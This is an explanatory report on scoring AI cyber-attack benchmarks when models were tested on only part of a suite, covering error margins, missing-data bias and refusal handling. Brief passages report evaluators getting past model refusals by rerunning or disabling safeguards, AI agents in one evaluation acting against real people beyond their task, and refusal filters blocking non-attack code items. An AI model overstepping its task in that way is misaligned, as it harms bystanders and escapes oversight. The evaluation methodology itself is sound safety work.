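# Comparing AI models' cyber capabilities when some were tested on only part of the benchmark suite

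## How cyber capability is scored and why models miss part of the tests

A cyber capability evaluation measures how well an AI model can attack computer systems, which includes finding a weakness in a program, writing code that exploits it, and moving from one machine to the next. AI developers run these evaluations, as do the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that publish many of the results. The evaluator gives the model a test problem, or task, along with ordinary hacking tools, and checks whether the model succeeded. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in the same way, and a suite is all the benchmarks that an evaluator normally uses to measure cyber capability.

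Models are easiest to compare when each was tested on the whole suite, but often one was not. In July 2026, the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* placed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a chart of overall cyber capability using a single benchmark, while the other models on the chart had been tested on more. A model's coverage is the share of a suite's tasks, and of its kinds of task, that the model was tested on. Low coverage matters more in cyber evaluation than in some other fields because the kinds of test differ so much.

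### Three kinds of test

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) sorts cyber tests into five categories, including question sets on security knowledge and tests of how models handle private data. In the study, models scored around 70% on knowledge questions but only 20 to 40% in contests where they had to attack and defend over many steps. How much a model knows about exploits is evidently a poor guide to how well it can write them. The institutes' published comparisons are based on practical tests, and three kinds are common.

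The oldest kind of test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) problem, which comes from contests for human hackers. The contestant breaks into a deliberately weakened program or server and retrieves a secret string, the flag, as proof. CAISI's CTF benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 difficult challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed, and a model's score is the percentage it solves. UK AISI has a similar collection, called its narrow cyber tasks, which covers skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). It grades these tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 tasks, of which 18 suit a technical person with little security background, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in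 the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten.

Exploit development starts from a known flaw in real software. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives the vulnerable source code and the patch that later fixed it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark marks progress with 16 milestones, also called flags, which are unrelated to the secret strings in a CTF. Two flags are for running the patched code, three for triggering the bug (for instance, with a crash), four for forging or reading objects inside V8's protective sandbox, five for reaching memory outside it, and two for taking control of the program. The last flag is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker's own code runs.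 All nine models in the study reached the patched code on at least 38 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Under the standard setup, only Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution, on 18 vulnerabilities. CAISI scores each model by the percentage of available flags it captured.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. The Last Ones, which UK AISI built, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets, and the path from first access to full takeover has 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The usual score is the average number of steps completed, which can give quite a different picture from the number of complete takeovers. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The network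 has no defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The range is also a single task despite its many steps, and UK AISI treats comparisons from its ranges as weaker evidence than those from its narrow tasks because it has so few ranges.

### From attempts to a score

An attempt is one run of a model at a task. Model outputs are partly random, so the same model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. UK AISI usually gives models five attempts at each narrow task and reports the average share that succeed. Lee and Brumley give three attempts and count a flag as captured if any attempt captures it. On the 18 vulnerabilities where Mythos Preview reached arbitrary code execution, it typically did so in two attempts out of three. Such a vulnerability counts as a full success under best-of-three scoring but as two thirds of one under averaging, so two models' scores are comparable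 only if both were scored by the same rule.

Models being compared also need the same budget. A token is a short word or a fragment of one, and a token budget caps how much text a model may read and write during an attempt. UK AISI has long allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow tasks, compared with 100 million on The Last Ones. CAISI allows one million "weighted" tokens on CTF-Archive-Diamond, counting output in full and input at a fraction. ExploitBench instead has a cap of 300 turns. These choices affect scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models were given ten to a thousand times the usual budgets on several benchmarks, scores rose substantially on many, including on cyber tasks. UK AISI knows that its 2.5-million cap understates what models can do. According to its *How fast is autonomous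 AI cyber capability advancing?*, it keeps the cap so that results stay comparable over the years, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for the institute to estimate how long a task they can manage.

Even with the rules fixed, a score is an estimate. The standard error gives the typical size of its chance error, and for a success rate p over n independent tasks, one attempt each, it is

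√( p × (1 − p) / n ).

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run, scored 39.3 ± 2.9% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. That is 112 of 285 tasks solved. The standard error formula gives √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points, which matches the published figure. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so here it runs from 33.6% to 45.0%. If the method's assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way contain the true value 95% of the time. The main assumption is that the 285 tasks behave like a random draw from a larger pool of similar tasks.

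Published charts use different kinds of error bars. On CAISI's benchmark charts for GLM-5.2, the bars extend one standard error on each side. On the ExploitBench chart in the Kimi K3 assessment, they show 95% confidence intervals, which would be about twice as long for the same data.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes independent outcomes. CAISI reports 21.4 ± 0.9% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and the formula gives 0.9 for 1,968 outcomes, which is 41 vulnerabilities times 16 flags times three attempts. (The three attempts are a guess from how well the numbers match.) But the flags for one vulnerability are not independent, since a model that cannot trigger the bug is unlikely to capture the higher flags. If a model always won or lost all of a vulnerability's flags together, the benchmark would have 41 independent outcomes and the standard error would be 6.4 points. For a claim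 about V8 vulnerabilities in general, the right value lies between the two, probably well above 0.9. Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI scored the same model at 24% on the same benchmark, a difference about as large as chance would plausibly produce if 0.9 were correct.

### Forms of partial coverage

The mildest gap is a benchmark with some tasks left out. UK AISI's full narrow suite has 96 tasks, but its comparison of open-weight models used only 70, to keep older models in the comparison. UK AISI checked that the open-weight models still matched the same closed models on all 96 tasks with a larger budget. The task count also differs between publications. McFadyen and colleagues used 71 tasks, and The Decoder, a technology news site, gave 95 when it covered the institute's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Such a gap is sometimes not apparent from the published score. CAISI's 32% score for the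 Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond is imputed, meaning CAISI ran a subset of the tasks and used a statistical model to estimate the rest.

A model may also have no results for a whole benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Pro has no ExploitBench result in CAISI's table of July 2026. In the cyber data that McFadyen and colleagues analyse, ten models took the CTF tasks and only five of those took The Last Ones. The newest tests have results for the fewest models. When UK AISI published results for Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted route in, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) noted that tests of other companies' models were still to come.

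A model can also take every task and still get less of a chance at it. UK AISI's chart for The Last Ones combines runs of very different number and length:

| Model | Attempts up to 10 million tokens | Attempts up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 | none |

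Running five attempts instead of ten makes an average score noisier but doesn't bias it, whereas it can only lower a best-of score. A smaller token budget biases scores downward. A model that is still making progress when it stops at 10 million tokens scores lower than it would have at 100 million, and repeating the short run doesn't correct this. The bias is also uneven because, as UK AISI observes, recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets.

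### Why the gaps arise

The most obvious reason models miss part of the tests is cost. In Lee and Brumley's study, the average attempt at an ExploitBench task cost $0.77 with the cheapest model, MiniMax M2.7, and $204 with Mythos Preview. At those rates, three attempts at all 41 tasks cost about $95 with MiniMax M2.7 and $25,000 with Mythos Preview. The costs of running cyber ranges also vary widely. A 100-million-token run of The Last Ones cost UK AISI roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, while the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro was $1.19. Testing tends to cost the most for the strongest models, for which a full set of results would be most useful.

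Deadlines also limit testing. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. Ten runs of that length would take almost 18 days in sequence. Evaluators can run attempts in parallel, but only within the provider's rate limits. An assessment is also much less useful if it appears long after the model's release. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared a week after release.

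For that assessment, though, UK AISI and CAISI said they ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted. CAISI normally downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, as it did with GLM-5.2. Moonshot AI planned to release Kimi K3's weights by July 27, four days after the assessment came out.

Models also miss tests because environments break. A cyber task is a small computer system that works only while its parts remain compatible. CTF contests typically last 24 to 48 hours and their servers go away afterwards, so anyone who wants an old challenge has to rebuild it by hand. *CTF Archive* (Gupta, Gabani and colleagues, 2025) collects and preserves old challenges to address this problem. Lee and Brumley warn that an exploit that works today may fail tomorrow because a library it relies on has changed, so they froze every dependency they could identify. Connections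 to the model can fail too. When Lee and Brumley added coaching messages to runs of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, failures of the provider's interface that cut attempts short became about three times as common, and the number of vulnerabilities on which the model reached the patched code fell from 40 to 29. An evaluator can count an incomplete run as a failure, which lowers the score, or discard it, which lowers the coverage. The Zero Energy results, at least in press accounts, exclude incomplete runs. GPT-6 Astra and its successor solved the range in every completed run, but readers would need the number of incomplete runs to know how much this leaves out.

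Gaps caused by refusals are harder to handle because they cluster in particular skills. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's narrow tasks, mainly those in reverse engineering, and UK AISI got around this by asking again a few times. CAISI used versions of the closed American models with the system-level safeguards switched off. An evaluator without such access might lose most of the results for one skill and very few for the others.

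An evaluator may also hold tests back for safety. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, well outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of this work under tighter controls around the start of October, as it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A model that arrived during the pause could easily lack results on the hardest tests.

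Finally, models miss tests because the suites change. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* describes laboratories and testing firms replacing benchmarks that the best models have outgrown. UK AISI's narrow tasks are close to that point: Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones on every attempt, even under the 2.5-million cap. CAISI now lists two older cyber benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench, as historical, though their results still feed into its capability estimates. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that UK AISI has built a series of harder ranges since The Last Ones. As a result, older and newer models have results on different tests, and nobody may be willing to pay to run the missing ones.

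### The error that the usual margin leaves out

A score from part of a suite carries chance error from the tasks and attempts that the evaluator ran. It also carries error from the tasks left out, on which the model might have done much better or much worse. Further attempts at the same tasks will not reduce this second error. CAISI's table of July 2026 illustrates how large it can be. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, each with a standard error of 1.1 points, so chance could explain the difference. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, the same two models scored 48.4% and 70.5%. An evaluator with time for ExploitBench alone would have reported a near tie, with a margin of a point or two. That margin would not have reflected the 22-point gap on the other benchmark, because the usual formula uses only the results that the evaluator already has.

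## Deciding what the score should stand for and recording what is missing

The near tie between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench is a fair result for exploit development in V8, and it misleads only if a reader takes it as a measure of overall cyber capability. An evaluator with only some of the results therefore has to decide what the score should stand for, and establish why the other results are missing, before calculating anything. CAISI's January 2026 draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, similarly begins with defining an evaluation's objectives and selecting benchmarks before turning to running tests and analysing results.

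### What the score should estimate

The simplest option is to estimate the score the model would have got on the whole benchmark, as CAISI did when it imputed 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond. But few readers care about those 285 challenges themselves, and many would rather know how often the model would succeed on similar tasks outside the benchmark. Others want a capability level that covers several kinds of task, as shown in the Kimi K3 assessment's chart.

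*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes the full-run score from performance on similar tasks. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all the potential items similar to those in the benchmark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published the paper in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

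Suppose that a model has some chance pᵢ of solving task i in one attempt. Its benchmark accuracy is the average of those chances over the n tasks in the benchmark,

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n,

and its generalized accuracy is the same average over the whole population of similar tasks. The evaluator can estimate both with the same number, the share of attempts that succeeded. The margins of error differ, though. Take a model that solves 20 of 50 tasks every time and fails the other 30 every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 40%, because repeating the test would change nothing. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, since another 50 tasks from the same population might have suited it better or worse. The formula for the standard error gives √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points.

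Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose a second model reliably solves 24 of the same 50 tasks, including ten that the first model fails, but fails six that the first model solves. The second model is certainly 8 points better on this benchmark, but the 95% confidence interval for its lead on similar tasks runs from about −7.5 to +23.5 points, so the first model may well be better on those.

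Keller and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares the resulting intervals on GPQA-Diamond and points out that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also explains that the usual margin, calculated from the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The ± 2.9 points that CAISI attached to GLM-5.2's CTF score is therefore a valid margin for CTF challenges like those in the benchmark, but too wide for the 285 challenges themselves.

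The three benchmarks do not test cyber skills in general. The two definitions apply to any benchmark, but an evaluator who wants generalized accuracy has to say which tasks count as similar. The 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench might reasonably represent other recent vulnerabilities in V8, but the formula does not make them represent flaws in web servers or phone software. They were not drawn at random from a list of all V8 vulnerabilities, so even the claim about V8 relies on judgement.

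Another NIST finding may be more useful for partial testing. NIST's statistical model, a generalized linear mixed model, treats question difficulties as random draws and can separate variation between questions from inconsistency in an AI model's repeated answers to the same question. The tested AI models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of BIG-Bench Hard questions, one about tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, models answered any one question more consistently, but their success varied more from question to question. Leaving out half of the table questions would therefore reduce precision more than leaving out half of the logic questions. On the logic questions, inconsistency on the same question accounts for more of the variation, so repeated attempts do more to improve precision.

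### Average score and underlying ability

A capability level differs from either accuracy. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) call for AI evaluations to rest on an explicit theory of capability. They argue that a score is evidence of capability only once somebody has defined capability. They think most evaluators have adopted a theory without noticing. Evaluators who report an average are following what psychologists call classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. Under this theory, capability is average performance, and every task counts equally.

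Item response theory (IRT), which CAISI uses for its charts, instead assumes that each model has a latent ability, which can't be observed directly. The chance of success on a task depends on this ability and the task's difficulty. If an evaluator replaces half of a benchmark with harder tasks, a model's average score falls. In classical test theory, the quantity being measured has then changed, whereas in IRT the model's ability is unchanged and its score is lower because the tasks are harder.

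Jo and Wilson tried both approaches on seven small open models and eight sets of questions, mostly word puzzles and short reasoning problems. The approaches generally agreed on how the models ranked, but equal accuracy did not always produce equal ability estimates. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category test and a sarcasm test, but received a lower ability estimate on the sarcasm test because its questions were easier. The models were far weaker than those in current cyber evaluations and the questions were unrelated to hacking, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large such differences would be on a cyber suite.

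This distinction makes little difference in CAISI's version of IRT when the models have complete results on one benchmark. That version lets tasks differ only in difficulty, so two models that took the same tasks and solved the same number get the same ability estimate. More elaborate versions, in which some tasks are more informative than others, can give them different estimates. The distinction becomes important when the models took different tasks. A model that scores 50% on the easy half of a benchmark has the same average as one that scores 50% on the hard half, but the second score indicates higher ability.

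The correction for difficulty assumes that a single level describes the model well. Jo and Wilson also describe alternatives, including a family of statistical models that represent capability as a list of skills, each of which a test-taker has or lacks. A task may require several skills together. This seems to fit a CTF challenge in which the contestant has to reverse-engineer a program before breaking its encryption, but the evaluator has to specify which skills each task needs. Jo and Wilson do not claim that any of these theories is best. They ask evaluators to state what a higher score should mean, how the tasks divide into skills, and which conditions they held fixed, and to check where feasible whether the conclusions hold under another theory.

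Jo and Wilson accept that a simple average is good enough as an engineering tool if it tends to rise when models become more useful, but they argue that it still involves assumptions about which differences are meaningful and which are noise. These assumptions matter more once people reuse the score for another purpose. A developer who tracks one model from week to week on the same tasks can probably ignore them, but an evaluator who places a partly tested model on a public chart can't, because the model's position depends on them.

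Evaluators should choose what the score stands for based on the claim they want to make. "DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve about a third of CTF-Archive-Diamond" is a claim about benchmark accuracy, while "This model can exploit about a third of new V8 vulnerabilities" is about generalized accuracy. To claim that "Chinese models are some months behind American ones in cyber capability", evaluators need a score that represents capability level.

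### Why a result is missing

Missing results do the least harm when the reason they are missing is unrelated to how the model would have done. Statisticians usually distinguish three cases, following work Donald Rubin published in 1976. The cases' standard names are confusing, so it helps to identify each case by why the results are missing.

Statisticians call results "missing completely at random" when the chance that a result is missing depends on neither the task nor the outcome. An evaluator who draws 60 of 285 CTF challenges by lot creates gaps of this kind. Lee and Brumley did something similar with attempts on ExploitBench. They ran Anthropic's four models five times per vulnerability but the other models only three times, so for their main results they kept the three Anthropic attempts with the lowest seed numbers. A seed labels an attempt and starts its random choices, but it has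 no bearing on how well the attempt goes, so this selection doesn't favour any model. The average of the remaining results is still unbiased, though its margin of error is larger.

Results can also be missing for reasons the evaluator has recorded. Suppose an evaluator runs all the easy tasks in a suite like UK AISI's but, because the practitioner and expert tasks take longer, runs only half of those, chosen at random within each level. Hard tasks are now more likely to be missing, so the plain average is too high. But within each level, the tasks that ran are on average no easier or harder than the rest, so the evaluator can score each level separately and weight it by its number of tasks in the full suite. Rubin calls this "missing at random", although the gaps are not random in the everyday sense. This correction needs some results at every level, so it doesn't work if none of the expert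 tasks ran, even when the reason is on record.

Gaps are worst when the reason a result is missing depends on what the result would have been, which statisticians call missing not at random. If an AI company's safety filter ends a run whenever it detects working exploit code, the missing runs are the successful ones, and the average of the others is too low. If an evaluator stops runs that seem stuck, to save money, and discards them, the average is too high. Weighting by difficulty fixes neither problem, because the missing results differ from the recorded ones even among equally hard tasks.

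Selective publication has the same effect on a whole suite. If a developer leaves out benchmarks because the scores were poor, their absence depends on the results. DeepSeek's own benchmark results made V4 Pro look about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used a suite it had committed to before seeing the results, and found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI does not claim that DeepSeek left out poor scores, and the gap could have other explanations, such as public test questions ending up in the training data. Fixing the suite in advance at least prevents the evaluator from selecting benchmarks based on their results.

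An evaluator can't tell from the remaining scores which case applies, because the answer depends on the missing ones. They can rerun a sample of the missing tasks and compare the results, or rely on a record of what went wrong. That record is more trustworthy if the evaluator writes down each reason when the gap arises, before anyone sees the scores.

### An example with ten tasks

A small benchmark illustrates how much the reason can matter. It has ten tasks, six short and four long, and two models make one attempt at each:

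| Tasks | Cost per attempt | Solved by model A | Solved by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 short | $2 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 long | $50 | 1 | 3 |
| All 10 | $212 in total | 6 (60%) | 7 (70%) |

Now suppose model A arrives late, when the evaluator has $12 left, which is enough to run the short tasks. Model A scores 5 out of 6 on them, or 83%. Compared with model B's full score of 70%, model A appears to be 13 points ahead when it is really 10 points behind. Comparing both models on the short tasks alone doesn't fix this, because model A also leads there, by 83% to 67%.

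With another $100, the evaluator could draw two of the four long tasks by lot. Half of the possible draws include the one that model A can solve. Giving the short tasks a weight of 0.6 and the long ones 0.4, as in the full benchmark, the estimate is

0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 70%

if the draw includes that task, and 50% if it doesn't. Each estimate is 10 points off, but their average is the true 60%. Without the weights, the evaluator would get 75% or 62.5%, both too high. Since the evaluator knew that length was the reason for the gaps, weighting removed the bias, though two long tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

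Evaluators must also decide how to score refusals. Suppose model A takes all ten tasks, but the provider's safety filter blocks three of its runs, two of which would have succeeded. Model A solves 4 of the remaining 7 tasks, so its score is 40% if blocked runs count as failures and 57% if they count as missing. The 57% is close to the 60% it would have scored without the filter, but only because the filter happened to block solvable and unsolvable tasks in roughly their usual proportions. If all three blocked runs would have succeeded, the two scores would have been 30% and 43%.

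Suppose that out of N attempts, S succeeded and the provider or the model refused R. If the other attempts would have gone the same way, the score without refusals must lie between S/N and (S + R)/N, which here is between 40% and 70%. This range requires no assumption about why those runs were refused, so it is the honest thing to report when the evaluator cannot rerun them.

### How to count refusals

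Real refusals can change scores even more than in the example. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran AI models three times on each of the 39 challenges in Cybench, a CTF benchmark, and counted refused runs as failures. The last column below gives the score that each of six models would have had if they had dropped those runs instead:

| Model | Refused runs, of 117 | Score with refusals as failures | Score with refusals dropped |
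|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | none |

GPT-5.6 Terra is 21 points behind DeepSeek V4 Flash if refused runs count as failures, and 12 points ahead if they are dropped. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 11 challenge runs that it did not refuse, but this does not justify a perfect score, because those runs are not a random sample. Kassianik and colleagues labelled a run as refused only if it had failed, so dropping refused runs can only raise a score. They describe Claude Fable 5's 0% as the result of a policy filter, not as evidence that the model lacks the skill.

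Refusals also concentrate on certain kinds of task. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well language models simulate software environments and games, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 items about code but only 11 of 334 about games. Almost all the refusals came from filters against harmful cyber content, although the benchmark does not require attacks. If an evaluator drops such runs, far fewer code items remain, and the score measures a different mixture of skills.

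Evaluators have handled refusals in several ways. GlobeBench counts them as failures because a simulator that declines to answer is of no use. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, does the same because it tests the whole product, including the provider's filter. Its researchers' organisation had not enrolled in OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work, so some of the refusals depended on the account as well as the model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), on biosecurity, leaves refused runs out of its pass rate but reports how often they occur. *PentestEval* (2025) reruns them, which works well when refusals are sporadic. It had only 6 in 648 runs of the stages that produce exploits. UK AISI also used reruns to get past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals. Rerunning would hardly have helped with Claude Fable 5, which refused all 117 times.

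A refusal counts as a failure if the score should describe what an ordinary customer gets from the product. If the score should instead describe what the model could do for an attacker who gets around the safeguards, a refusal is a missing result, probably with a cause tied to what the model was about to produce. In that case, the best remedy is to remove the cause. CAISI did so only partly, because switching off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models removed filters outside the model but not the model's own trained tendency to refuse. CAISI measured refusals separately by running 10 ExploitBench tasks with the normal safeguards on and counting how many messages the model completed before it stopped cooperating. Evaluators who can't switch off the safeguards can report the range from S/N to (S + R)/N. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the range is 79.5% to 88.0%, which is still informative.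 For GPT-5.6 Sol, it is 9.4% to 100%, and the evaluator should say that the test did not measure the model's capability.

### The coverage table

An evaluator can record all this in one table per suite, with a column for each model. The table below uses the two cyber benchmarks from CAISI's July 2026 report. A benchmark counts as complete if CAISI gives a measured score and marks none of it as imputed. The margins are standard errors.

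| | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks run, of 41 | 41 | 41 | No result reported |
| ExploitBench score | 21.4 ± 0.9% | 40.7 ± 1.1% | None |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks run, of 285 | 285 | 285 | A subset, size not stated |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond score | 39.3 ± 2.9% | 70.5 ± 2.7% | 32%, imputed, no margin given |
| Reason for gaps | No gaps | No gaps | Not stated |
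| Attempts per task | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Budget per task | 300 messages (ExploitBench), 1 million weighted tokens (CTF) | Same | 1 million weighted tokens (CTF) |
| Safeguards during the capability tests | The model's own | The model's own; system-level ones off | The model's own |
| Refused runs | None in a separate check on 10 ExploitBench tasks | Not stated for the capability tests | Not stated |
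| Treatment of refusals in the score | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The row for reasons should be specific enough to tell Rubin's cases apart. "Drawn by lot", "expert tasks cut to save money" and "connection failed after six hours" are useful entries, but "technical issues" is too vague. A list of the individual tasks behind the table also helps, because correcting the scores later by weighting requires each task's kind and difficulty and the reason for any missing result. The list should also record any change to the test itself. For example, CAISI ran its own version of ExploitBench with coaching messages switched on, whereas Lee and Brumley's standard setup has none.

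A table like this covers only the suite that the evaluator chose. It has no row for cyber ranges because CAISI's report includes no such test. CAISI's table of results also omits the two historical benchmarks used in its capability levels, so readers cannot count the tasks on which each level is based.

The most important unknowns in DeepSeek V4 Pro's column are the size of the CTF subset and why the score covers only a subset. If CAISI chose the tasks at random, 32% is a fair estimate of the full-run score, and knowing the number of tasks would be enough to work out a rough margin of error. If the subset consists of the runs that happened to finish, the estimate could be biased in either direction, and a wider margin would not correct the bias.

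## Calculating the margin of error when part of one benchmark was run

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a subset of CTF-Archive-Diamond's 285 challenges but did not specify the subset. Suppose, for illustration, that it chose 60 challenges at random and ran each once, and that the model solved 19 of them, or 32%. The right margin of error depends on what the 32% is meant to measure.

### From the tasks that ran to the whole benchmark

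If the 32% stands for success on similar CTF challenges in general (generalized accuracy), the usual formula applies with n = 60:

√(0.32 × 0.68 / 60) = 0.060, or 6.0 percentage points.

The size of the benchmark doesn't enter into this, because the pool of similar challenges is far larger than either 60 or 285.

If the 32% stands for the score that a full run would have produced, the error is smaller. The evaluator already has 60 of the 285 results, so only the other 225 are unknown. Let n be the number of tasks that ran and N the number in the benchmark. Let m be the share solved among the tasks that ran, and r the share that the model would have solved among the missing ones. The full-run score is

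(n/N) × m + (1 − n/N) × r,

so an evaluator who reports m is wrong by (1 − n/N) × (m − r). With a draw by lot, m and r are averages over two random groups from the same pool, and the variance of their difference is p(1 − p)/n + p(1 − p)/(N − n). (A variance is a squared standard error, and variances of independent errors add up.) Multiplying by (1 − n/N)² and simplifying gives the standard error of the estimated full-run score:

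√( p(1 − p)/n × (1 − n/N) ).

The factor 1 − n/N is the finite-population correction. Some textbooks use (N − n)/(N − 1) instead, which makes almost no difference here. For 60 challenges out of 285, the correction lowers the standard error from 6.0 to 5.4 points. The table gives the standard error with and without the correction for other hypothetical subsets, all at a 32% success rate.

| Challenges run, of 285 | Error for similar challenges | Error for the full-run score |
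|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.5 points | 8.1 points |
| 60 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 120 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 285 | 2.8 | 0 |

The correction reduces the margin by only 5% for an evaluator who ran a tenth of the tasks, but it matters a lot at high coverage. The two columns differ in the last row because a full run leaves no uncertainty about the full-run score, but the model might still do better or worse on other challenges. The columns are also related through the squares of the errors. Going from 60 challenges to the full benchmark adds an error of 5.4 points, going from the benchmark to similar challenges adds 2.8, and 5.4² + 2.8² is about 6.0².

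With 60 challenges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 44% for the model's score on similar challenges, and from about 21% to 42% for its score on the full benchmark. Both intervals assume that the 60 challenges were chosen at random. CAISI's figure comes from item response theory, which accounts for how hard the missing challenges are, so its margin of error could be smaller than that of a plain average.

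### More attempts do not replace missing tasks

So far each task had one attempt. With several attempts per task, chance enters in two places, because tasks differ in how well they suit the model and because the model is inconsistent on the same task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. If pᵢ is the model's chance of solving task i in one attempt, let B be the variance of these chances between tasks, and W the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the variance between attempts at the same task. For n tasks with k attempts each, the squared standard error of the average score is

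B/n + W/(n × k)

for similar tasks in general. For the average chance over the N tasks of the benchmark itself, the finite-population correction applies to the first part only:

(B/n) × (1 − n/N) + W/(n × k).

Extra attempts increase k, which reduces the W part. They leave the B part alone, and only more tasks can reduce that.

How much this matters depends on the sizes of B and W. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12, W is 1/6, and repeated attempts could remove up to two thirds of the variance. Repeated attempts seem to remove far less in cyber tests. For a 2024 joint report with UK AISI, US AISI tested OpenAI's o1 on the 40 challenges of Cybench, with ten attempts at each. It reported an average success rate of 34.5% with a standard error of 7.1 percentage points, which it calculated from the spread of the 40 task averages, not from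 the 400 separate attempts.

Those two numbers are enough to estimate B and W. The variance of the task averages is 40 × 0.071² = 0.20, which should equal B + W/10. Because each attempt either succeeds or fails, B + W equals p(1 − p), which here is 0.345 × 0.655 = 0.23. So B is about 0.20 and W about 0.03, which means that for most tasks, o1 either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. A single attempt per task would have given an error of 7.5 points, so the nine further attempts at every task reduced the error by 0.4 points.

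Each row of the table shows a different way to divide 400 attempts, using these values of B and W. The first two rows use Cybench's own tasks, and the other two assume that similar tasks are available.

| How the 400 attempts are spread | Error for similar tasks | Error for the 40 Cybench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 20 attempts each | 10.0 points | 7.1 points |
| 40 tasks, 10 attempts each | 7.1 | 0.9 |
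| 80 tasks, 5 attempts each | 5.1 | Not applicable |
| 400 tasks, 1 attempt each | 2.4 | Not applicable |

If an evaluator skips half of Cybench and doubles the attempts on the rest, the error in the estimated score for all of Cybench rises from 0.9 to 7.1 points. Even unlimited attempts at the 20 tasks that were run would leave the error at 7.1 points, because the evaluator has no results on the other 20. Repeated attempts are valuable only when every task has been run and the question is about those tasks alone.

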